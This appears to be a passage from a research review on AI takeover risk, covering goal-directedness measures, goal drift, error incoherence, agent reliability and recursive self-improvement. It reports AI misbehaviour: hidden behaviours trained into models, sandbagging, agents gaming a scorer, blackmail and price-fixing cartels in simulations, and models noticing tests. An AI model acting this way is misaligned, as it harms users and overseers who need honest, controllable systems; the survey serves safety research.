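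The observer first writes the candidate goal as a utility function U. Real agents make mistakes, so the observer considers every level of success at U that is possible, and for each level takes the most random behaviour that achieves it. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) This keeps out any habits that the goal doesn't explain. The observer then uses whichever of these model behaviours best predicts what the system does:

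MEG = the maximum over π* of E[ Σ ( log π*(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ].

Here π* is a model behaviour, and π*(d | s) is the probability of choice d in situation s under that model. There are n options, the sum covers all the system's choices, and E is the average over what the system actually does.

In the simplest example, a mouse can go left or right and can tell which side the cheese is on. Suppose it goes to the cheese 90% of the time. The best model behaviour also does so 90% of the time, and its average score, using base-2 logarithms, is 0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1, or about −0.47. Random guessing scores −1, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, about 0.53 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets 1 bit, and one that chooses at random gets 0.

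MEG measures an amount of evidence, so it grows with the number of choices, which makes it hard to compare systems that face problems of different sizes. Ten separate choices like the mouse's would give 5.3 bits, which typically favours the cheese hypothesis over chance by about 40 to 1. A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time also gets 0.53 bits, because assuming it wants to avoid cheese predicts its behaviour equally well.

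### When nobody knows the goal

The goals that matter most for takeover are ones that nobody assigned. To measure goal-directedness when the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues calculate MEG for a class of utility functions and take the highest result. They represent the utility function as a small neural network and adjust it to predict the behaviour as well as possible. The adjustment can get stuck before it finds the best function, so the result is only a lower bound on the highest MEG in the class.

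The class must leave out the system's own actions. Otherwise Shah's construction applies, and every system that behaves predictably gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would therefore not be very informative. If the class leaves out what the system is pursuing, the score will be misleadingly low, so a low score is weak reassurance unless the observer has thought of the right goals.

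A high score can also point to the wrong goal. In one experiment, an agent crossed a small grid while wind blew it towards a cliff. The researchers enlarged the target area and gave the agent the best possible behaviour for reaching it. Its score for the true goal fell, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. The search over unknown goals still gave a high score, because the agent always went to the nearest part of the target and so looked as if it were aiming for only that part.

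One of their theorems is more encouraging for anyone testing for long-term goals. If an agent can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must appear at least as goal-directed about tomorrow as about next week. A tester can therefore see signs of a long plan before it finishes, but can't tell from those signs whether the agent wants tomorrow's result for its own sake or as a step towards something else.

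Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that watching an agent in one setting tells us only part of what it will do in another. They imagine a medical AI that knows exactly how two treatments affect its usual patients, but then meets patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two models of the world can both fit everything seen so far and still imply opposite treatments for the new patients. Watching the AI treat more of its usual patients would not help predict its choice, so a tester has to change the situation.

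### Ability and effort

MEG doesn't separate effort from ability. A mouse with a poor sense of smell gets a low score however hungry it is. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what a model achieves with what it could achieve by fully using the abilities it has:

GD = (R − R0) / (R* − R0).

R is the model's average result, R0 is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result the model would get if it fully used its relevant abilities. If random stacking gives a 15 cm tower, and the model could build an 18 cm tower but builds a 17 cm one, its GD is 2/3.

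The difficulty is finding R*. In one task, a model had to choose two blocks from a set and stack them into the tallest possible tower. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error. The researchers separately asked the model to measure a single block and recorded its error. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of that size and always stacks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. If the real model built lower towers than the simulated builder, it was failing to use an ability it had.

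A second task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, the model also had to build the towers, while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and Wikipedia passages interrupted it. The last task combined all of this with blocks of unknown height.

The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but did not. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

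Models with high ability did not always show high goal-directedness. GPT-4o could carry out a building plan almost perfectly when that was its only task, but did no better than other models when it also had to make the plan. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is some evidence that the measure captures a stable trait. But no task involved more than five blocks, and the models date from early 2025 or before. OpenAI's agents of July 2026 worked for days to get past a scorer, so they hardly showed the same lack of effort.

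The measure also covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to finish quickly, and that aim would compete with measuring blocks carefully. A low GD could therefore mean that a model isn't pursuing any goal very hard, or that it is pursuing a different one. A model that hides its abilities could also do badly on the separate measuring task on purpose. R* would then be too low, and the model would look more goal-directed than it was.

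### Keeping a goal over time

The block tasks are short. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents would keep to a goal for longer by putting them in charge of a simulated investment fund. An agent might have the goal of maximising profit while emails and news stories pressed it to reduce emissions. The researchers measured *goal drift* by comparing its investments with those it made without pressure. If it put 80% of its budget into shares that suited its goal when left alone and 60% under pressure, its drift was 0.2. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, though every model drifted to some extent.

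*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift in newer models over 30 rounds of similar pressure. But when these models took over from an older one that had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 resisted this consistently across versions of the experiment.

In another version, the researchers changed the assigned goal from profit to low emissions after 15 rounds. Qwen3-235B kept pursuing profit, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning mode off. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 could reason first, it usually switched to the new goal. Persistence alone is poor evidence of a lasting goal, because the models that kept pursuing profit may have failed to notice the change or followed the pattern of their own earlier actions.

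Part of an agent's persistence can come from the control program around the model. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents kept working until they had completed a requested number of items. In some settings, agents with ordinary control programs never finished, but a program that tracked the remaining work raised the success rate to between 25% and 50%.

Even with a perfect record of an agent's behaviour, a tester must still decide which changes count as drift from its goal. An agent that changes its priorities because of new information may be doing its job well. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds no accepted criterion for telling such a change apart from losing the goal, and describes the proposed measures as early and not yet standardised.

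### Looking inside the model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model. They gave it mazes drawn in text, from 7 to 15 squares across, and let it see the whole maze. On average, 97% of its moves were optimal in the smallest mazes and 79% in the largest.

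They then changed the mazes without making them harder, by rotating them, reflecting them, flipping them along the diagonal, or swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. When the model needed a key to open a door on its way, it reached the goal every time.

A useless key led to more mistakes. When there was no door to open, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short, it collected the key in 67% of runs. The researchers suspect that it had learned from its training data that keys usually matter in games. This is a small example of how training can give a model an inclination that its instructions didn't contain, although a habit like this falls far short of planning.

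The researchers trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The best probes identified about 70% of the squares. They usually placed the agent and the goal close to their true positions, with an average error of less than two squares even in the largest mazes. Simpler, linear probes were only 39% accurate on mazes where the better probes reached 76%.

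These reconstructed maps help show whether a wrong move came from an inaccurate internal map or from not pursuing the goal. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the map decoded from the model. Some of these moves must have matched by chance, because there are only four directions. The real maze also predicted the model's moves slightly better overall than the decoded maps did. Still, many of the model's errors look like those of an agent heading for the goal with an imprecise map.

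Another probe tested whether the model's plans could be read from its activity. It predicted the model's next move 42% of the time before the model had reasoned and 66% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% by chance. The best probe got the first five moves exactly right 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. The model's activity therefore contains some information about later moves, though not much.

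It is less clear whether the model uses the information the probes found. When the researchers altered its internal activity to indicate that the agent or the goal had moved, its choices changed only if they altered every layer at once. They also abandoned a version in which part of the maze was hidden, because the model kept retracing its steps and walking towards known dead ends. GPT-5.1 Thinking, a much stronger model, had similar trouble. The successful tests therefore left out memory and exploration, which any long plan in the real world would need.

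### The critique of measurement

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. They dispute four assumptions behind the measures.

The first is that a score can separate pursuing a goal from being able to reach it. If the grid contains no cheese, a mouse looking for cheese and a mouse wandering at random get the same score. The same happens if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that MEG is zero for any outcome the system can't affect, and they interpret a low score as a lack of evidence of goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard agree that such cases are fairly easy to fix, and think correcting for ability, as Everitt and colleagues do, might help.

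They consider it much harder to say exactly what the goal is. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might want to eat the cheese now, or to claim it and eat it later. Each added detail creates another possible goal that fits the same behaviour. Experiments can rule out many of these, for instance by offering the mouse other food, but the proof by Bellot and colleagues implies that some ambiguity can remain after any amount of observation. A safety test needs only some of the distinctions, such as whether an agent wants a high score on this task or on all tasks.

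The measures also treat the agent as acting alone. Rajcic and Søgaard add a second mouse, so that each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. The causal diagram then contains a loop, which MEG's mathematics doesn't allow. Game theory offers ways around this, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious objection to using the measures to assess takeover, because people would react to what the AI does, and none of the measures described here resolves it.

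Finally, they dispute the idea that a goal leaves a recognisable trace inside a system. Different mechanisms can serve the same goal, and a mouse that looks for yellow things may find cheese without having any concept of cheese. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained other networks to tell from the weights which task each had learned, but these did no better than chance. The result has little bearing on the maze study, which examined the activity of a single model while it worked on a known task. However, the maze probes recovered the model's beliefs and plans, while its goal was given in the prompt.

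Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well an observer's model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. The MEG paper is compatible with most of this, since it follows Dennett and already warns that the result depends on which variables the observer chooses. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, and they recommend watching agents in realistic simulations. Whether an agent "really" wants computing power may depend on the observer, but researchers can still ask whether it will keep acquiring computing power in new circumstances, and the answer to that question does not depend on the observer.

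### A test that would bear on takeover

Suppose a company employs an agent to run its customers' computing jobs as cheaply as possible, and testers suspect that it also aims to keep computing power for itself. An adequate test would run in a sealed-off copy of the company's systems and include the following:

1. **Changed starting points.** The agent begins some runs with plenty of spare computing power and others with none.
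2. **New obstacles.** Partway through, an administrator closes whatever route the agent has been using to keep the power.
3. **Long duration.** Runs last for weeks and include several unrelated jobs, so that an aim belonging to only one job has time to disappear.
4. **A conflict of goals.** In some runs, the cheapest service requires the agent to give up computing power. In others, the assigned goal and the suspected one agree.
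5. **Control for ability.** In separate runs, testers tell the agent to keep as much computing power as it can, to find out how well it could do so.

A natural score adapts the formula for GD to the suspected goal:

H = (h − h0) / (h* − h0).

Here h is how often the agent keeps the power in the conflict runs, and h* is how often it does so when told to. The baseline h0 is how often it does so in otherwise identical runs where it cannot use the power it keeps. If h is 12%, h* is 52% and h0 is 2%, then H is 0.2. Without the baseline, an agent that carelessly left machines running would look like one hoarding them.

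In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute made a comparison much like the one h0 requires. They placed 23 models in 11 situations where the models could do something their users would not approve of, and varied 12 features of the situations independently. Whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything made little difference. The researchers regard this as some evidence that consequences don't strongly drive models' misbehaviour. They caution that the clues about what would work were fairly subtle, and that they don't know whether the models noticed them.

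A conflict of goals had a larger effect, especially in more capable models. Much of the effect in the newest Claude models came from a scenario in which a user asked for an urgent email opposing a purchase. When the goals conflicted, the models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email. This counted as misbehaviour but may have been harmless caution, so testers need to read what the agent did as well as check its score.

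Researchers must also have a hidden goal to test for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to avoid admitting it. An automated investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. One of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation, and in 58% with the best additional tool. A stronger investigator might do better, but a long-term plan in a model that was hiding it could be harder to find than flattery.

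The table shows how far the existing work meets the five requirements.

| Work | Starting points | Obstacles | Duration | Hidden goal in conflict | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacDermott and colleagues | Not varied | Wind | Short | Searches for unknown goals, no conflict | No control |
| Everitt and colleagues | Varied | Random errors and distractions | Short | None | Controlled |
| Arghal and colleagues | Varied | Walls and locked doors | Short | Only a distracting key | Partly, through decoded maps |
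| Arike and colleagues | Partly varied | Pressure to change goal | Over 100,000 tokens | Conflict, but with a visible goal | Partly, through a baseline run |
| Järviniemi and colleagues | Situations varied | None added midway | Short | Conflict, no known hidden goal | No control |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Varied conversations | Models trained not to confess | Short | Planted behaviours, no conflict | No control |

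None of these tests combines a long run, a hidden goal and a control for ability. Anthropic's blackmail experiment created a sharp conflict of goals, but it covered only one brief scene. To combine all three, testers could plant a known goal in a model, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with simpler behaviours, and check whether H detects it. They could then try the test on a model whose goals they don't know. A test that lasts for weeks would also give the agent many chances to notice that it is being tested. The Claude 4.5 models often noticed this even in the short situations that Järviniemi and colleagues used.

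## Whether failures on long tasks look like a wrong goal or like noise

An agent that pursues a wrong goal tends to fail the same way each time it attempts a task, while an inconsistent agent fails differently each time. A consistent wrong goal is the greater worry for takeover, because seizing control takes many steps that build on one another and probably many copies of a system working together. Copies that learned the same wrong goal in training would already share an aim. If ten copies instead each abandoned their task and picked one of five strange aims at random, the chance that all ten would pick the same aim is about one in two million, and otherwise they would interfere with each other.

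### The hot mess theory

The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that most work on misaligned superintelligence assumes a very intelligent system would be "supercoherent", meaning it would pursue one well-defined goal far more consistently than any person or institution. He doubted this because humans seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet and are still "a hot mess" of changing and self-defeating aims.

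He tested the idea by surveying fourteen scientists he knew, one of whom had two roles. Four listed 60 AI models, organisms, famous humans and institutions. Five ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six ranked it by coherence, which he described as how well a single fixed set of goals explains an entity's behaviour and how far it avoids undermining itself. The raters didn't know his hypothesis, and nobody ranked the list on both qualities.

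The raters judged the more intelligent living creatures to be less coherent, and they did the same for organisations and AI models. But they often disagreed about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot experiment.

Some readers thought the raters had mistaken simplicity for coherence. An oak tree seems coherent because a short description covers nearly everything it does, but an oak that needed water would never pull a lever to get it. The list of institutions also had a selection problem. Organisations that are neither clever nor well run rarely become famous, so the two qualities can appear negatively correlated among famous organisations even if they are unrelated in general.

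The more serious objection is that a system that is good at reaching outcomes is dangerous even if it is incoherent. Humans are often incoherent, and they still build roads and helicopters. One commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a forum copy of the essay, pointed out that its argument must also assume that a stronger agent can harm a weaker one only if it is more coherent. That assumption is false, because people regularly harm simpler creatures without being more coherent than them.

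Sohl-Dickstein had partly anticipated this. He suggested that an entity's effectiveness is roughly its ability multiplied by the share of that ability it applies coherently. If ability grows tenfold while the coherent share halves, the entity becomes five times as effective. Companies also have good reason to train for effectiveness, because customers pay for finished work.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

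Opinions about oak trees can't settle much about AI, so Sohl-Dickstein and others turned to measurement. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues ran models about 30 times on each question and split their error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. *Error incoherence* is then the share of error that comes from variance:

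Error incoherence = total variance / total error,

with both totals taken over all the questions in a set. It runs from 0, when every error is consistent, to 1, when every error is inconsistent. It has nothing to do with coherence in the sense of utility theory.

Suppose a model answers the same question ten times. The options are A, B, C and D, and A is right. We can write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and measure the squared distance between answers. If the model answers B every time, its average answer is (0, 1, 0, 0). The squared distance from that average to the right answer, (1, 0, 0, 0), is 2, and the variance is 0. The table compares this with two other sets of ten runs.

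| Answers in ten runs | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ten times | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A four times; B, C and D twice each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| A nine times, B once | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The last row matters for the dispute that followed. A model that is nearly always right gets the highest error incoherence of the three, because the little error it makes is almost all inconsistent. (Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version based on logarithms, but got similar results with squared distances.)

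### Longer reasoning and larger models

The research took place in summer 2025 and tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, repairs to real software that unit tests could check, and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its objectives.

On all of these tasks, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it gave a different reply in almost every run. Harder questions often take longer reasoning, so they also compared runs on the same question. Errors in the runs with above-median reasoning were much more incoherent than errors in the other runs, although accuracy was about the same.

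Giving models a larger reasoning budget improved their accuracy and slightly reduced error incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several attempts helped much more, since the variance of an average of E attempts is 1/E that of a single attempt. But an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file can't usually go back and average over other attempts.

The effect of model size was mixed. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent. On the hardest questions they were slightly more incoherent, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, which moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. In the larger networks, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

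In a blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal nobody trained it to have. They imagined an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They made an exception for goals that developers reward by mistake, since those would produce bias. OpenAI's agents of July 2026 probably fall under that exception, because their focus on the scorer seems to have come from training.

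### Two objections and a reply

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the measure isn't what people ordinarily mean by coherence. A superintelligence that almost never made mistakes could have very high error incoherence if its few mistakes were inconsistent, and a broken model that always gave the same answer would score as perfectly coherent. Another reader added that randomness is sometimes the best strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors, and that it can be misclassified as noise under this measure.

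One of the researchers agreed with some of the criticism and said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would describe the measure more precisely. The team revised the blog post and the paper, replacing "incoherence" with "error incoherence" in the paper.

Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the hasty blog post but defended the research. He said it is much better for a model's small remaining error to be mostly variance than mostly bias, because with variance, any wrong goal the model pursues won't stay the same across copies or over time. He added that AI companies work hard to reduce total error but put no real pressure on how it divides into bias and variance. He also trusts measured trends more than thought experiments as a guide to superintelligence.

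A defender of the paper argued that the measure also matters because scattered failures are some evidence that training did not produce a very capable planner with the wrong goal. Such a planner would identify which action served that goal and would normally take it every time.

That evidence is weak if the planner is hiding its goal. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a deceptive system would show up as bias, since it consistently brings about an outcome that nobody wanted. This is true once the system acts on its goal. Until then, it would give the intended answers on a test like a science quiz, where it has no reason to do otherwise, and the only errors left to measure would be genuine mistakes.

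Another LessWrong critic questioned the link between longer reasoning and more varied answers. On many questions, a short argument can make only one or two options look plausible, while a long argument can make a case for any of them. The link would then come from the questions, whichever model was answering. Comparing runs on the same question doesn't rule this out.

This objection affects what we should expect from stronger models. If long reasoning itself makes models erratic, a model of any ability will be erratic when it pursues a long plan for takeover. But if models are erratic because the questions are hard for them, they should become less so as they improve, and a later model may reliably carry out a plan that an earlier one could not.

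### Checking the measure on newer models

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) found that the problem in the last row of the table affects the results on model size. When each run gives a single letter, the logarithmic version of the score is roughly the number of runs that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the number of runs that are wrong. If the most common answer is right, those are the same runs, so the score is about 1. A model that is right in eight of nine runs scores 1, while a model that gives the same wrong answer in eight runs and the right answer in the other scores 0.125.

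As a model improves, its most common answer is right more often, so its error incoherence can rise even as its answers become more consistent. Graham and colleagues therefore tried four other measures of inconsistency, such as how often two runs of the same question disagree, on three open-weight model families. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in every family. This removes most of the support for the idea that language models become less consistent as they get larger. But rising accuracy doesn't explain the effect of longer reasoning, since models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about for longest, which should have lowered their error incoherence.

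The same researchers also tested 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They asked each model 175 clear questions 20 times each, and another model grouped the answers to each question into incompatible positions. One question was what the model would do if it found a way to copy itself beyond its developers' control. The models averaged 1.06 positions per question. But the researchers designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions, and it used single questions without tools, so it is weak evidence about whether an agent would stay consistent for a week.

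Models that researchers deliberately made to misbehave did much worse. One had learned to write insecure code, which earlier work found makes models broadly misaligned. It averaged about 2.4 positions per question and gave five incompatible identities in 20 answers when asked who it was. Such models may often say alarming things, but they are poor evidence of how a system with a stable wrong goal would behave.

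### How reliable agents are

Takeover would depend on long sequences of actions, and agents are still inconsistent at those. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times each on general-assistant and customer-service tasks. The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

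(2p − 1)².

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1 for consistency, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models. They chose similar kinds of action from run to run but in different orders. Over two years of releases, accuracy rose a great deal but overall reliability improved only slightly, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. These results support Sohl-Dickstein's doubts about scale better than error incoherence does, although an agent that fails the same way five times gets the same score as one that fails in five different ways.

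Agents do worse on longer tasks in some kinds of work. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models in more than 23,000 runs. On software tasks, agents completed an average of 90% of the work on the shortest tasks and 44% on the longest, but in document processing the average fell only from 74% to 71%. The strongest models had the most "meltdowns", in which an agent's tool use suddenly becomes disorganised. Meltdowns occurred in up to 19% of runs, and the researchers attribute the strongest models' higher rate to their more ambitious strategies.

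Mistakes can cluster within a run even when an agent behaves inconsistently between runs. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs and found that a wrong step made the next step 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. If an agent errs on 3% of the steps that follow a correct one, it errs on 33% to 42% of those that follow a mistake. After their first mistake, agents completed the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. Software agents recovered more often because they could detect mistakes from error messages and failed tests.

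Present agents would therefore probably bungle a long takeover attempt, especially because they would get little honest feedback from the people they were trying to deceive. But a run that goes wrong can continue in the same direction, and error incoherence doesn't measure this because it compares only separate runs. Copies that can communicate also don't need to choose the same aim independently, unlike the ten copies in the opening example. OpenAI's agents worked together for days in July.

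Some failures on long tasks are already fairly consistent from run to run. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a test in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, by Andon Labs, which made the test, reports that Claude Fable 5 once planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. These simulations reward profit, so the results are weak evidence of a goal that Fable 5 would pursue elsewhere. But they do show that a model can sustain the same kind of misconduct through a long task in most of its attempts, which is hard to describe as noise.

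## Whether such a system could rapidly improve itself

A system too weak to take control might first build a stronger one, which is the indirect route in premise 5. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for this route in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpassed every human at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine than any human could, and the better machine could then design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

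Yudkowsky developed this into a prediction about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, which then speeds up development further. He thought this might take a single system from roughly human ability to far beyond it in weeks or less. The argument doesn't apply directly to moderately capable AI, because Good assumed a machine that was already better than everyone at everything. A system that is brilliant at programming but poor at choosing research projects may speed up AI research a lot without being able to do it alone.

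Hanson debated the prediction with Yudkowsky in 2008 and thought it very unlikely that one system would get so far ahead. In his view, a capable mind consists of many separate parts, each useful for a limited range of things, and progress comes mostly from small improvements by many people and firms, who buy from and copy each other. He imagined a start-up called UberTool that planned to make tools for making better tools, use them on itself in private, and emerge strong enough to dominate the economy. He argued that sensible investors would turn it down, because a firm working alone gives up everything it would normally get from other firms.

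Hanson has been right so far that leads don't last. OpenAI moved ahead in 2024, and Anthropic has since caught up. His view of the parts has held up less well, because a language model's abilities all depend on one set of weights, and a better training method can improve many abilities at once. An AI company can also put thousands of copies of its best model to work on its own research, which makes it less dependent on outsiders than UberTool would have been, though it still has to buy its chips.

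### Whether each doubling comes sooner

How far such a process goes depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find. In a common model, S is the quality of AI software, meaning how much ability a company gets from a given amount of computing power, and C is all the research effort that has gone into it so far. Then

S = C^r.

Doubling the quality takes twice the total effort if r is 1, about 2.7 times if r is 0.7, and about 1.6 times if r is 1.5.

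Now suppose AI does all the research, so that effort per month grows in step with S. Each doubling of quality takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but the researchers work twice as fast. It therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. With a first doubling of 12 months, the results are:

| r | Each doubling takes | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Time to improve 32-fold | Time to improve about 1,000-fold |
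|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long as the last | 16.2 months | 39.4 months | 9.9 years | 53.5 years |
| 1 | as long as the last | 12 months | 12 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times as long as the last | 9.5 months | 4.8 months | 3.3 years | 4.4 years |

At r = 1.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than five years. Something must stop the process before then, so the model is useful only for the early doublings.

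All the times in the table are proportional to how long the first doubling takes. If that doubling took 3 months, software would improve 32-fold in about two and a half years even at r = 0.7. Progress could be very fast before it slows down, and the slowdown might come too late to help people.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If efficiency triples in a year while inputs double, r is log 3 / log 2, or about 1.6. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Davidson and Tom Houlden's 2025 model of a software intelligence explosion used values from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier estimated about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, whose development is unusually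 well documented.

Davidson thinks many of these estimates are somewhat too high, because some methods only help in large training runs. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model in 2025 with 10^25 operations and another in 2026 with 3 × 10^25. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so the measured efficiency gain is about 3.3 times. But if the company had used only 10^25 operations in 2026, the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, a gain of 2.5 times. The lower figure is the relevant one when software improves but the chips stay the same.

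Davidson considers this a small correction, but on his invented numbers it lowers r by about a quarter. That would take r from 1.2, where progress accelerates, to 0.9, where it slows down. He wants AI companies to publish the data that would show how large the correction is. Until they do, nobody outside those companies can say with much confidence whether r is above or below 1.

### Chips and the work that people still do

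The table also assumes that labour is all that research requires. In fact a thousand tireless AI researchers would have to share chips to find out which of their ideas work. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR uses a rough formula from Greenblatt, in which the speed of research is

labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

If AI labour grows in proportion to software quality and the supply of chips stays fixed, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the last. For r = 1.5 that factor is 1.08, so the doublings get longer, and a 32-fold improvement takes 5.9 years instead of 3.3. The doublings get shorter only if r is above about 1.8.

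This probably exaggerates the limit somewhat. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments, and companies keep buying chips. Kwa puts the growth of computing power at threefold a year, which by the same formula would speed up research by a factor of about 1.6 each year with no extra labour. But companies have to pay for those chips and wait for factories to make them, so faster software progress won't suddenly accelerate this part of the growth.

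The work that AI can't yet do also limits how fast research can go. If people must still do a fifth of the research at their old pace, the research as a whole can't go more than five times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. Five times is still very fast, and the human share may shrink. For now, that share seems to include the most important decisions. Anthropic describes its engineers as directing and reviewing code that Claude writes. METR found in October that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training without human help, although researchers there reported "signs of life".

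### Anthropic's doubled pace

That finding comes from the most detailed investigation so far, which METR released on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

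METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3, a range based partly on judgement. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

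Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across the methods METR tried, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others are, which would explain the 1.4.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the central figure, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Readers can't check most of its reasoning, though, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

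The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of notes that began in 2024. OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents for that because they weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic got the same boost from reinforcement learning a year later. METR partly allows for this, since it thinks causes other than AI assistance probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but it attributes the fact that progress is still fast mainly to AI.

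If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's progress should settle at its new pace, since OpenAI's was roughly steady after its change in 2024. If AI assistance is instead the main cause of the speedup, better models should keep increasing the pace, unless something else slows it down.

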